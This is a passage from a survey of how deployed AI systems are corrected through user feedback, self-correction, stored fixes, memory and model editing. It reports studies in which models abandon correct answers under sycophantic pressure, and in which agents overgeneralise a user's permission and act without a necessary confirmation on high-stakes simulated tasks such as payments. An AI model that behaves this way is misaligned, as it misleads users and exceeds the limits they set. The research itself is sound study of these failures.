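Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much more a model can repair after a user objects than it can alone. They took 500 difficult requests, including programming, mathematics and logic problems, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model that they assumed to be valid. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four damaged versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, by reversing a cause and its effect, deleting an essential detail, swapping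 a name or number, or inverting a logical condition. In one example, a database command loses its condition and deletes every user account instead of only the inactive ones. The researchers checked 64 of the damaged answers by hand and found 92.2% clearly wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the short objection that a user might send. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised every damaged answer twice, once with the objection and once with only an instruction to improve the answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the problem.

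For comparison, the researchers used 1,000 cases from real conversations. They left out objections that reflected only one user's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan.

| Source of errors | Model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% |
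| Real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

The paper's figures for the smaller model on planted errors are inconsistent. The breakdown by error type averages 49.2% without feedback and 80.8% with it, a gain of 32 points instead of 35.

The larger model repaired most planted errors without any feedback, but every answer it received contained an error. In the running example, 900 of 1,000 outputs are valid. Even at a repair rate of 86.3%, revising all 1,000 would reduce the number of errors only if the model spoiled fewer than 9.6% of the valid ones. A user's objection can direct the revision to an output that is more likely to be wrong, but the experiment does not measure this benefit.

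The results from real conversations are weaker evidence. The judge assessed whether a revision addressed the objection, even if the objection was mistaken, and it applied the same test to revisions by a model that had never seen the objection. Human annotation also supported the judge less well on these cases, with chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. The gains of 19 and 27 points therefore reflect how often models follow an objection more than how often the answer becomes correct.

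The amount of detail in the objection made a large difference, especially for the smaller model.

| Feedback on planted errors | Example | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only says "wrong" | "Nope." | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | "I think you mixed up cause and effect." | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Gives the fix | "It should be True, not False." | 95.6% | 80.8% |

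The researchers tested the two weaker kinds of feedback on a sample of 400 answers. In a separate breakdown for the larger model, the rates were lower but in the same order: 81.7% without feedback, 84.9% after a bare "wrong" and 90.9% when the objection named the problem. For reversed causes and effects, a bare "wrong" reduced the repair rate from 84.8% to 79.6%, perhaps because the model changed some other part of the answer. A product that offers only a thumbs-down button therefore collects the least useful kind of objection.

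### Why model judges preferred unrepaired answers

Developers often compare two answers by asking a language model which is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the larger model's revisions made without feedback in 37.8% of the planted cases and those made with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Some of its preferences for revisions made without feedback may be sound, since both revisions often repaired the error and the one without feedback could be better in other ways.

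Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at the cases where only the revision with feedback resolved the problem. On planted errors, the judge preferred the repaired answer in 54.6% of these cases for the larger model and 80.8% for the smaller. On real conversations, the figures were only 34% and 54%, respectively.

One cause seems to be that a model has trouble judging errors it cannot repair. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers from the smaller model, it chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time if it had been able to repair the same error without feedback, and 72.2% if it had needed feedback. The judge also favoured style. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes to tone and formatting, and fewer to content, than those made with feedback.

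The judge could recognise the errors when nothing else differed, preferring the original answer to its damaged copy in at least 96.6% of cases for every type of error. A revision changes much more of the text, so one wrong condition is easier to miss.

Some of the judge's apparent mistakes on real conversations may be errors in the resolution labels, given the kappa of 0.24. The planted errors provide firmer evidence that a judge's preference is a poor test of whether feedback helped. This weakness may also explain why an automatic scoring model used earlier by Yuhan Liu and colleagues (2025) rated answers regenerated from scratch above answers revised with users' feedback.

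### Questions that a conversation rescues

A conversation can also help the model by giving it a better question. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and morality with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They also asked each model every question 50 times without a user. For GPT-4o, accuracy with a user was higher than the model's accuracy alone on 15% of questions and lower on 57%; for Llama, it was higher on 44% and lower on 39%.

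The researchers then examined conversations that ended with the right answer to a question the model got right less than 10% of the time on its own. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in 49% of these conversations, and Llama in 43%. In about 10%, the model started with a wrong or unclear answer and improved during the conversation. In the remaining half or so, users chose the right option although the model had not given it, and some of them may have guessed.

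These percentages describe only successful conversations, so they do not give the chance that a conversation will lead to a right answer after the first attempt fails. They do suggest that the model's right answers came less often from later correction than from the way the user first phrased the question.

Users' wording could also make the model fail. In over 300 conversations, users ended with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. When it failed, it was often because the user had asked a different question or left out essential information. Supplying the missing information would then probably help more than objecting to the answer.

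### Self-correction without outside information

Models would need fewer objections from users if they could reliably find their own errors on a second attempt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by having models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

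Earlier researchers had reported improvements, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore never revised a right answer, so its accuracy could not fall. With this method, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on the same common-sense questions.

Newer results are better, particularly on tasks where a model can check its answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks that included SAT problems, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Such an assignment can be hard to find, but it is easy to check by substituting the values.

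| Model and task | Accuracy before → after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% → 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% → 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% → 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions | 34.2% → 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

Averaged over the five models, self-correction improved results on every task, so the broad claim made in 2023 no longer holds. But on the expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost as many correct answers wrong as it made wrong answers correct. The second attempt also uses extra computation, which could instead be used to generate more independent answers. Huang and colleagues compared these two uses in 2023. With nine answers each, a majority vote reached 88.2% and a debate among copies of the model reached 83.0%. Stav and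 colleagues did not include a vote, so their results do not show which use is better.

A more accurate model may repair a smaller share of its own errors. In Li (2026), *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% of its errors on mathematics problems, while a more accurate DeepSeek model repaired 16.7%. Li suggests that stronger models' errors are harder to correct. However, DeepSeek made only about 30 errors in 500 problems, so its 16.7% represents about five repairs.

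Models may also fail to use knowledge they have. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning, placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is the percentage by which accuracy is lower when the error is in the model's answer. For example, a drop from 80% to 28.4% would be a blind spot of 64.5%, the average Tsui found. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary instruction data, in which the examples almost never show a writer correcting a mistake.

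Tests with planted errors probably overstate how much changing the presentation helps models catch errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) nevertheless recommends having the model review its work in a fresh session, where the text no longer appears as its own output.

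### Correct feedback that the model does not use

Even when a user is right and explains the error well, the model may give another wrong answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten further attempts at each question they got wrong. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake using the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer in this feedback.

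Accuracy rose quickly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below that of an ideal model that used all the feedback. Even the best models remained 15–25% below this target on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% below it on graduate-level science questions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models tested, an automatic classifier attributed 62.8% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the question set and mode, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with the classifier in 96% of the cases they checked.

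On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after the feedback had rejected them, even though with four options, three rejections are enough to identify the right one without any reasoning. To prevent this, the researchers drew 25 new answers at a time and discarded those the model had already tried. Accuracy improved but stayed below the target. The researchers could not explain the shortfall by the models' initial confidence, familiarity with the topic or number of reasoning steps, and different models failed on different questions.

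These results seem to conflict with the 95.6% that Don-Yehiya and colleagues report, but the most detailed feedback in that study included the fix. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the model still had to work out the answer, so some of what they call resistance may be a lack of ability. Their experiment also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of feedback.

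### Giving way to mistaken objections

An assistant that accepts every objection avoids repeating rejected answers, but it also abandons correct answers that users reject by mistake. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the tendency to adopt a user's view even when it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues (2024) traced it partly to training on human ratings that reward agreement. *Are You Sure?* (2023) had already reported that challenging models' answers lowered their performance.

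In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model changed 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers to wrong ones after pushback, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. At these rates, objections would improve accuracy only if more than about three quarters of them concerned wrong answers.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separated pressure from evidence. They applied pressure by proposing a wrong answer without a reason and asking whether the model was sure. They supplied evidence by giving the model a reference note or presenting the same note as the user's opinion. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

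| Model | Right answers lost under pressure | Wrong answers corrected with a note | Corrected with the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Training a model to withstand pressure can also make it worse at using evidence. On a fact-checking set, the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave up under pressure fell by 32.9 points after such training, but the rate at which it used evidence to correct its answers fell by 48.9 to 53.7 points. Training on examples of both pressure and evidence weakened this trade-off without removing it. Ma and colleagues found that largely the same model components drive both behaviours, which may be why developers find it hard to change one alone.

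Larger commercial models also change their answers when users object, but how much depends on how the user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven of these models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In the main test, a model judged whether an action in a short story was morally wrong, received one line of pushback and answered again. After subtracting the changes that occurred when the model answered again without pushback, the researchers found that the remaining effects, in percentage points, differed widely between models.

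| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers under either kind of pushback. The models' rankings under the two kinds were almost unrelated (the average correlation was −0.01), so a single sycophancy score can mislead a developer who is choosing a model.

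These moral questions have no agreed right answer, so a changed judgement is not necessarily an error. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which do have right answers. On these problems, one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working. Counting only changed answers would not distinguish between these behaviours.

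### Telling justified objections from mistaken ones

A system can first determine whether the objection concerns the user's intention or a fact. When the employee writes "the other Lena", the assistant should accept the correction without evidence, because she knows which Lena she meant. If she says that a company was founded in 1978, the assistant can check the year in the commercial register. If she disputes a calculation or a piece of code, it can redo the calculation or run the code.

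A system should not revise its answer just because the user offers an argument, since the argument may be wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier research in which ChatGPT often failed to defend correct answers against invalid arguments. The model's own earlier reasoning can also mislead it. When Huang and Zhang planted a derivation in the conversation, it could keep the model from abandoning a wrong answer as well as a right one, so the system should solve the problem again from scratch instead of rereading its first attempt.

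If the system cannot check the fact, it can combine its original confidence with the usual reliability of objections. Suppose users object to 50% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. For an answer with a calibrated confidence of 86%, the chance that it is wrong after an objection is

0.14 × 0.50 / (0.14 × 0.50 + 0.86 × 0.05) = 62%

At a confidence of 98%, the same calculation gives only 17%. The assistant should probably reconsider the 86% answer, but keep the 98% answer and tell the user how it reached that answer. In practice, teams rarely know how often users object to right answers, and a model may be highly confident in a popular misconception.

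An assistant can also reduce the influence of the user's tone by comparing both answers in a fresh session, without revealing which one the user prefers. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a casually confident rebuttal persuaded models 84.5% of the time. It changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but only by 17.1 percentage points. This difference rose to 24.6 points, the highest of any setting, when the model acted as a judge. The judge may still miss errors that the model could not have repaired itself, as happened in the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. If the comparison is inconclusive, the assistant can tell the user that it could not confirm either answer and ask for a source.

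## Storing corrections without retraining the model

A stored correction is a fix that the system keeps outside the model's weights and applies again when a similar request arrives. The system needs a store of fixes, a test for whether a new case matches one, and an action that replaces or adjusts the output. In the office assistant, the store might hold the note "Lena means Okafor". The test checks for the name "Lena" without a surname, and the action selects Okafor's meeting. Such a fix takes effect at once, and developers can read or delete it.

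### How far a correction should reach

The main difficulty is scope, the range of cases a fix applies to. Suppose the employee writes "Lena" without a surname in 100 requests a year. In 60 of them, she is working on the budget and means Okafor. In the other 40, she means Hoffmann 30 times and Okafor 10 times. Without a stored fix, the assistant always picks Hoffmann.

| Choose Okafor when | Errors repaired | Valid outputs spoiled | Errors remaining |
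|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no fix) | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The request is exactly "Move my meeting with Lena to Thursday" (3 budget requests) | 3 | 0 | 67 |
| The request concerns the budget | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| The request contains "Lena" | 70 | 30 | 30 |

The narrow fix is safe but nearly useless, and the broad one creates 30 new errors. The best of the four fixes depends on a condition that the employee didn't mention when she wrote "the other Lena", so the assistant has to guess the condition or ask her about it.

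A small difference in wording can determine whether a stored correction applies. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), which describes a memory for software agents, gives the example of a database query for people aged at least 18. The agent writes "age > 18", which leaves out the 18-year-olds, and the stored fix changes this to "age >= 18". The same fix would be wrong in a query for people strictly above 18. The system therefore saves each fix with the conditions for using it, and a trained selector either chooses one stored fix or uses none.

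### How Alexa learned from second attempts

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa sometimes transcribed a request for the band Imagine Dragons as "play maj and dragons" and replied that it couldn't find the artist. Some users then repeated the request more clearly. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias et al., 2020) describes a system that finds successful second attempts like these and substitutes them for the faulty wording when it comes up again. The system learns the substitutions without hand-labelled data.

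1. It takes three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and divides them into sessions. A session contains one customer's successive requests to one device, with at most 45 seconds between them.
2. It converts each request into an interpretation, such as "music, play, album: Despicable Me". Each interpretation is a state in the model, so different wordings of the same request add to the same evidence.
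3. It ends every session in one of two absorbing states, success or failure, which a session cannot leave once it has entered them. A final "stop" counts as failure, and so does leaving after Alexa could not handle the request. All other sessions count as successes.
4. It counts how often each interpretation leads to each other interpretation, to success and to failure, and turns the counts into probabilities.

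Let Q be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one interpretation to another in one step. Q² gives the probabilities for two steps, Q³ for three, and so on. Adding them all up gives

N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The entry Nₛₜ is the expected number of times that a session starting at interpretation s passes through interpretation t. If rₜ is the probability that t leads directly to success, then

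score(s → t) = Nₛₜ · rₜ

is the probability that a session starting at s ends successfully at t. The system calculates this score for s itself and for every interpretation that users reach from it. If another interpretation has the highest score, that becomes the rewrite. If s has the highest score, Alexa leaves the request alone.

Suppose "maj and dragons" succeeds 5% of the time, leads to "imagine dragons" 40% of the time and otherwise fails. "Imagine dragons" succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise fails. The only nonzero entry in Q is 0.40, so Q² is zero and N = I + Q. The rewrite scores 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 and the original scores 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, so the system rewrites "maj and dragons" as "imagine dragons".

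The score of 0.36 reflects both how often users rephrased the request this way and how often the rephrased request succeeded, so it does not predict how often the rewrite will work. If everyone whose request came out as "maj and dragons" wanted the band, the rewrite would succeed about 90% of the time. Including the share of users who rephrased this way guards against odd rephrasings. If only 4% of sessions had continued with "imagine dragons", the score would have been 0.036, and Alexa would have kept the original request.

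But popular substitutes can also get high scores. If another 45% of users had given up on the band and asked for pop music, and this had succeeded 95% of the time, pop music would have scored 0.43 and become the rewrite. Ponnusamy and colleagues found such errors, including "play swaggy playlist" becoming "shuffle my songs" and a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" becoming one for "Carter Four". They suggest that these errors can arise when a request fails for a period and users ask for something similar instead.

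A statistical filter removes some of the bad rewrites. A separate model estimates from the request and Alexa's response whether the user had a problem. The system then compares the problem rate with and without each rewrite, and blocks the rewrite if a Z-test finds that the rate is higher with it at a significance level of 0.01. The filter may miss a bad rewrite that few people trigger, because there may be too little data.

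The system stores the remaining rewrites as pairs, such as "play babe shark" and "play baby shark", in a database that it updates daily. Alexa looks up the exact wording of a request and applies the rewrite without asking, because asking for confirmation would also be a nuisance. This method misses wordings that are not in the database. For comparison, the team trained a neural network that could rewrite any request. On 5,679 different requests that the database system had rewritten, 93.4% of the database's rewrites were accurate, compared with 55.2% of the network's. The test excluded requests that only the network could have repaired.

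In a live test of over two weeks, rewriting requests reduced the defect rate by more than 30% compared with leaving them unchanged. Three months after release, 11.8 rewrites made results significantly better for every one that made them significantly worse. This win/loss ratio counts distinct rewrites, not affected users, and omits rewrites without a significant effect. If a user accepts the wrong song without objecting, the system records the session as a success and learns nothing from the error.

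### When rewrites change the data used to judge them

Alexa learned rewrites from users' second attempts, but once it applied a rewrite, users no longer needed to make those attempts. This created a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this loop made the rewrites unstable.

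In the two-state example, Alexa hears "maj and dragons", silently changes it to "imagine dragons" and plays the right band. If the model learns from the new logs without accounting for this change, the original wording appears to succeed 90% of the time instead of 5%. All other paths now account for at most 10% of sessions, so no rewrite can score higher than the original. The model drops the rewrite and the old error returns. Users start rephrasing again, the model relearns the rewrite, and the cycle repeats.

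Treating every rewrite as if the user had said it causes a different error. If "play la da dee" works well but Alexa changes it to "play lady", users will appear to go from "la da dee" to "lady" and then fail or rephrase. The model will then treat a good request as one that needs a rewrite.

The 2022 remedy uses both readings of the logs and weights them by how well the rewrite performs. If Alexa changes request i to k and the user then makes request j, the model includes a link from i to k with weight α, a link from k to j with weight β, and a direct link from i to j with weight γ. The weight α is the probability that requests do better with this rewrite than without it. The others are

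β = α^ρ and γ = 1 − αβ

where ρ, a number from 0 to 1, measures how similar the user's next request is to the rewrite. A similar next request suggests that the rewrite did not give the user what she wanted, so it weakens the path through the rewrite. With ρ = 1, a good rewrite with α = 0.95 has a direct link of only 0.10. A bad one with α = 0.10 has a direct link of 0.99, and the model largely ignores it. To estimate α, the system needs outcomes for unchanged requests as well as rewritten ones.

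The new model separated good rewrites from bad ones better than the old one. The area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between finding good rewrites and avoiding bad ones, was 27.45% larger. When the team repeatedly retrained both models on new feedback, the old model got worse and the new one improved. In a live test that ran for nearly six weeks in six languages, the new model reduced defects by 22.73% (German) to 31.22% (French) compared with the baseline.

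The method depends on the model that assesses whether a request succeeded, and it needs enough data to compare outcomes. Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge that it works poorly for rare or highly personal requests. If a widely used rewrite suddenly becomes wrong, the system may also need about as much negative feedback as it had earlier successes before it stops using that rewrite. Until then, users depend on separate filters that Amazon updates more often.

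### Linear correctors

Alexa's method needs many users to make the same request. In *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) propose correctors that can learn from a single known error. They want a corrector to be simple, learn without repeated rounds of training, and leave the system's existing skills and earlier fixes intact. Their design keeps the original model unchanged and adds a classifier that recognises cases likely to produce the error, with a new decision rule for those cases.

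The classifier represents each case as a list of numbers, which can include the model's internal signals. It first centres these numbers and rescales them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. If x is the known error, it flags a new case y when

(x, y) > α(x, x)

where (x, y) is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching numbers) and α is a threshold between 0 and 1. A case is flagged only if it extends far enough in the direction of the known error.

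Gorban and colleagues prove that with enough dimensions, one such line usually separates an error from an enormous number of correct cases. In their simplest version, all cases lie in a ball with n dimensions, and the error is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The corrector then separates the error from M correct cases with probability above 1 − θ if

M < θ(2α)ⁿ

With α = 0.8 and θ = 0.01, this guarantee covers only one correct case in 10 dimensions, but about 160 million in 50 dimensions and about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ in 100 dimensions.

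Real data are rarely spread evenly through a ball. Gorban and colleagues extend the result to many other distributions, as long as no very small region contains too much of the probability. The relevant dimension can be much lower than the number of features, because many features may vary together. The guarantee does not apply to ambiguous requests such as those about the two Lenas, because no classifier can separate identical inputs.

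The guarantee protects correct cases from the corrector but does not ensure that the corrector will catch the next similar error. In high dimensions, a random case almost never triggers the corrector, so a repeat of the error must closely resemble the original to be caught. Clustering known errors and building one corrector for each cluster can widen the range of errors caught.

Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, remove the assumptions about dimension and the shape of the data. Their corrector doesn't replace an answer but accepts or rejects it. For each label, it reduces the model's internal signals to a single number and sets a threshold that catches a chosen share Δ of M known errors. The probability of catching a new error is then at least

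(Δ − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2Mε²))

for any ε between 0 and Δ, so the developer can use the value that gives the highest guarantee. With 288 known errors and Δ = 0.917, the guarantee is about 81%. With only 45 known errors and Δ = 0.778, it falls to about 54%. The known errors must be independent samples from the same source as the new cases, and the developers must choose the method of reducing the signals without using those samples.

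Tyukin and colleagues tested the corrector on photographs of broken pottery from five classes. Because they had little data, they used the same samples for both purposes, which broke the second condition. In two classes, the corrector accepted 58% and 73% of the errors in the test set, above the theoretical limits of 39% and 46%. They attribute this to small numbers, since these classes had only 12 and 15 errors, but the broken condition may also have contributed. Across all classes, about 42% of the original answers were correct, compared with 69% of those the corrector accepted (calculated from the published tables). But it accepted only 18% of answers and rejected about 70% of the correct ones.

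### Rules that users write

A user who knows why an output is wrong can state directly which cases the correction should cover. In *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) of IBM Research give the example of a bank that approves loans for people over 30 with an income above 50,000 and a master's degree. The bank lowers the minimum age to 26, but its model, trained on old decisions, may still reject a 28-year-old.

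The system shows the user a rule that approximates how a loan-approval model makes decisions, and the user changes "age > 30" to "age > 26". When a 28-year-old applicant meets the new rule but not the old one, the system changes the age in the input to 31 and runs the model again. If the model now approves the loan, age was the obstacle, and the system returns the approval. If the model still rejects the loan, another feature, such as existing debt, may be the reason. Daly and colleagues call this approach a soft constraint. With a hard constraint, the system follows the user's rule whatever the model predicts, which suits legal requirements.

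In tests on four public datasets with a simulated user, soft constraints improved accuracy between rounds of retraining. They usually did better than hard constraints because they still used what the model had learned about other features. When the model was trained on only 2% of the data, its predictions were too poor for soft constraints to help much. In that case, hard constraints quickly outperformed a method that retrained the model on newly labelled examples.

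The simulated user had an unrealistic advantage because its rules came from the full dataset, including the test cases. Real users may write wrong rules or rules that contradict each other, and the experiments excluded such conflicts. The method also needs features that people understand. A bank employee can change an age limit but could not write a useful rule about individual pixels.

### Written memories for language models

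Language models can take corrections as ordinary text. *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (2022) presents MemPrompt, an early system that uses this approach. The model outputs its interpretation of a question along with its answer, so the user can correct any misunderstanding. When a similar question arrives, the system adds the earlier feedback to the prompt. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, describes related methods that store users' clarifications or corrections of a model's false beliefs.

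A model may not follow a correction placed in its prompt. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 19 tasks from one user's corrections of coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs. Six models attempted the tasks, which contained 29 checks of whether the agent followed earlier corrections.

| What the agent received | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No stored corrections | 31.6% |
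| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with conditions and automatic checks | 70.1% |

Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. Adding conditions and checks helped considerably, but choosing the relevant rules made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a system that turns a correction into a rule with a stated scope and, where possible, a test of whether the agent has followed it. The system stores no lasting rule for instructions that concern only one task, and it leaves ambiguous rules inactive. In later tests with simulated users, it had the lowest rate of broken preferences in all six comparisons. On one benchmark, the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna was 34.7%, compared with 73.6% with the best competing memory system. The rate for Claude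 Haiku 4.5 was still 68.8%.

Agents can also apply a correction too widely. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having users tell an agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent wrote a note about this and was later given high-stakes simulated tasks, such as making a large payment. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check in under 1% of cases. With their own notes, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task.

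Agents act unsafely partly because they write notes that are broader than the user's instructions, as 93% of 599 notes were. For example, an agent can record "Go ahead, no need to check with me" as "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions". When the two agents received the original conversation instead of notes, they still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases, so they also overgeneralised from an accurate record. The breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often an agent would act unsafely, which limits the value of checking notes by hand.

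Corrections about tone had similar effects. After users described how uncritical feedback had harmed them, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Liang and colleagues designed the high-stakes scenarios to reveal harmful behaviour and tested mostly one family of models, so these rates do not estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

The record can also be wrong. In an example from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and its memory recorded this as the user's preference. The assistant later cited that preference to justify a decision. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that tries to limit such errors by classifying each correction as temporary, specific to a situation or long-term. This makes the scope of each correction explicit, but the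 system still has to infer that scope from what the user said.

Removing a mistaken claim from an agent's memory requires editing its saved notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested two agents that could save users' mistaken claims and rely on them later. Explicitly asking an agent to edit its notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. Two such requests reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% for one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% for the other, although about three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes. A single strong instruction before the agent wrote its notes worked about as well.

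### Editing facts inside the model

Model editing puts a correction into the weights, usually through a small, targeted change for each fact. It is therefore not strictly a stored correction, but it has the same aim of fixing particular errors without retraining the whole model. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) lists three requirements, which restate the scope problem. Suppose a developer changes a company's founding year from 1987 to 1978. Efficacy means that the model gives 1978 when asked the question used for the edit, and generalization means that it also does so when a user rewords the question. Specificity means that answers about other companies stay the same.

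An edit that barely works can still score well on specificity, which measures whether unrelated answers stay the same. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that several methods left unrelated answers intact on one benchmark only by doing much worse on the edited facts, rephrased questions and earlier edits. A developer who compared methods on specificity alone could therefore choose one that fails to correct the model's errors.

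Damage can also build up over many edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) applied 20,877 edits in sequence. With earlier methods, the model's scores on general language tasks fell to nearly zero, typically within 4,000 edits. The paper's own method kept most scores stable to the end, although one task declined noticeably. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), two other methods lost general ability sharply after 20,000 edits, while a carefully tuned form of ordinary fine-tuning kept it through 100,000 edits and still stored nearly all the edited facts. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports that its method preserved general abilities better than a leading alternative over 10,000 edits.

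These results show that collapse can be avoided, but each success was reported by the researchers who proposed the method. The usual test can also make edits look more reliable than they are. In a teacher-forced test, the model receives the correct beginning of the answer and only has to predict the next token, whereas a user's question requires it to write the whole answer. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) found that high scores on teacher-forced tests often did not carry over to answers the model wrote in full, and that the gap widened as edits accumulated.

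## Retraining the model on user feedback

A stored correction helps only when the system recognises a case it applies to. Retraining changes the model's weights, so it can also improve answers to requests on which nobody has given feedback. Mistaken feedback affects answers just as widely, and developers cannot delete its effects from the weights the way they delete a line from a database.

To retrain a model, developers first have to turn users' reactions into a training signal, a number that training can increase or decrease. A reaction can be a corrected label, a corrected reason for a prediction, or the user's next message in a conversation.

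### Corrected labels and corrected reasons

When a user moves a message out of the spam folder, developers can add it to the training data with the label "not spam". Training then lowers the loss −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the loss from 2.30 to 0.22. Crayons, an image tool by Fails and Olsen, retrained on the corrected labels each time a user painted over a mistake.

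A label does not identify what misled the model. The sentiment classifier that Liu, Guo and Mahmud studied correctly rated "Panera is good" as positive, but about half of its evidence was the restaurant's name. A user who can correct only labels cannot fix this, because the label is already right, and the classifier will still misclassify "Panera gives me diarrhea".

Kulesza and colleagues (2015) let users correct the reasons for a prediction as well as the prediction itself, an approach they called explanatory debugging. Their prototype sorted messages by topic, showed which words had influenced each decision, and let users add words, remove them or change their importance. Participants who used it corrected mistakes more efficiently than those who used a conventional tool.

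Teso and Kersting (2019) developed explanatory interactive learning. The system chooses an example, predicts its label and shows which parts of the input influenced the prediction. If the label is right for the wrong reason, the user marks the irrelevant parts. The system then generates counterexamples, which are copies of the example in which those parts change and the label stays the same. If the user marks "Panera" as irrelevant in "Panera is good", the counterexamples could be "Monday is good" and "Chicago is good", both labelled positive, to teach the model to rely on "good" rather than "Panera".

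Both methods need an explanation that accurately describes what influenced the prediction, and a person who can judge it. A language model can write a reason for its answer, but that text may not describe how the model computed the answer. Recent research on chat assistants therefore mostly uses what people already write when using them.

### Follow-up messages and silence

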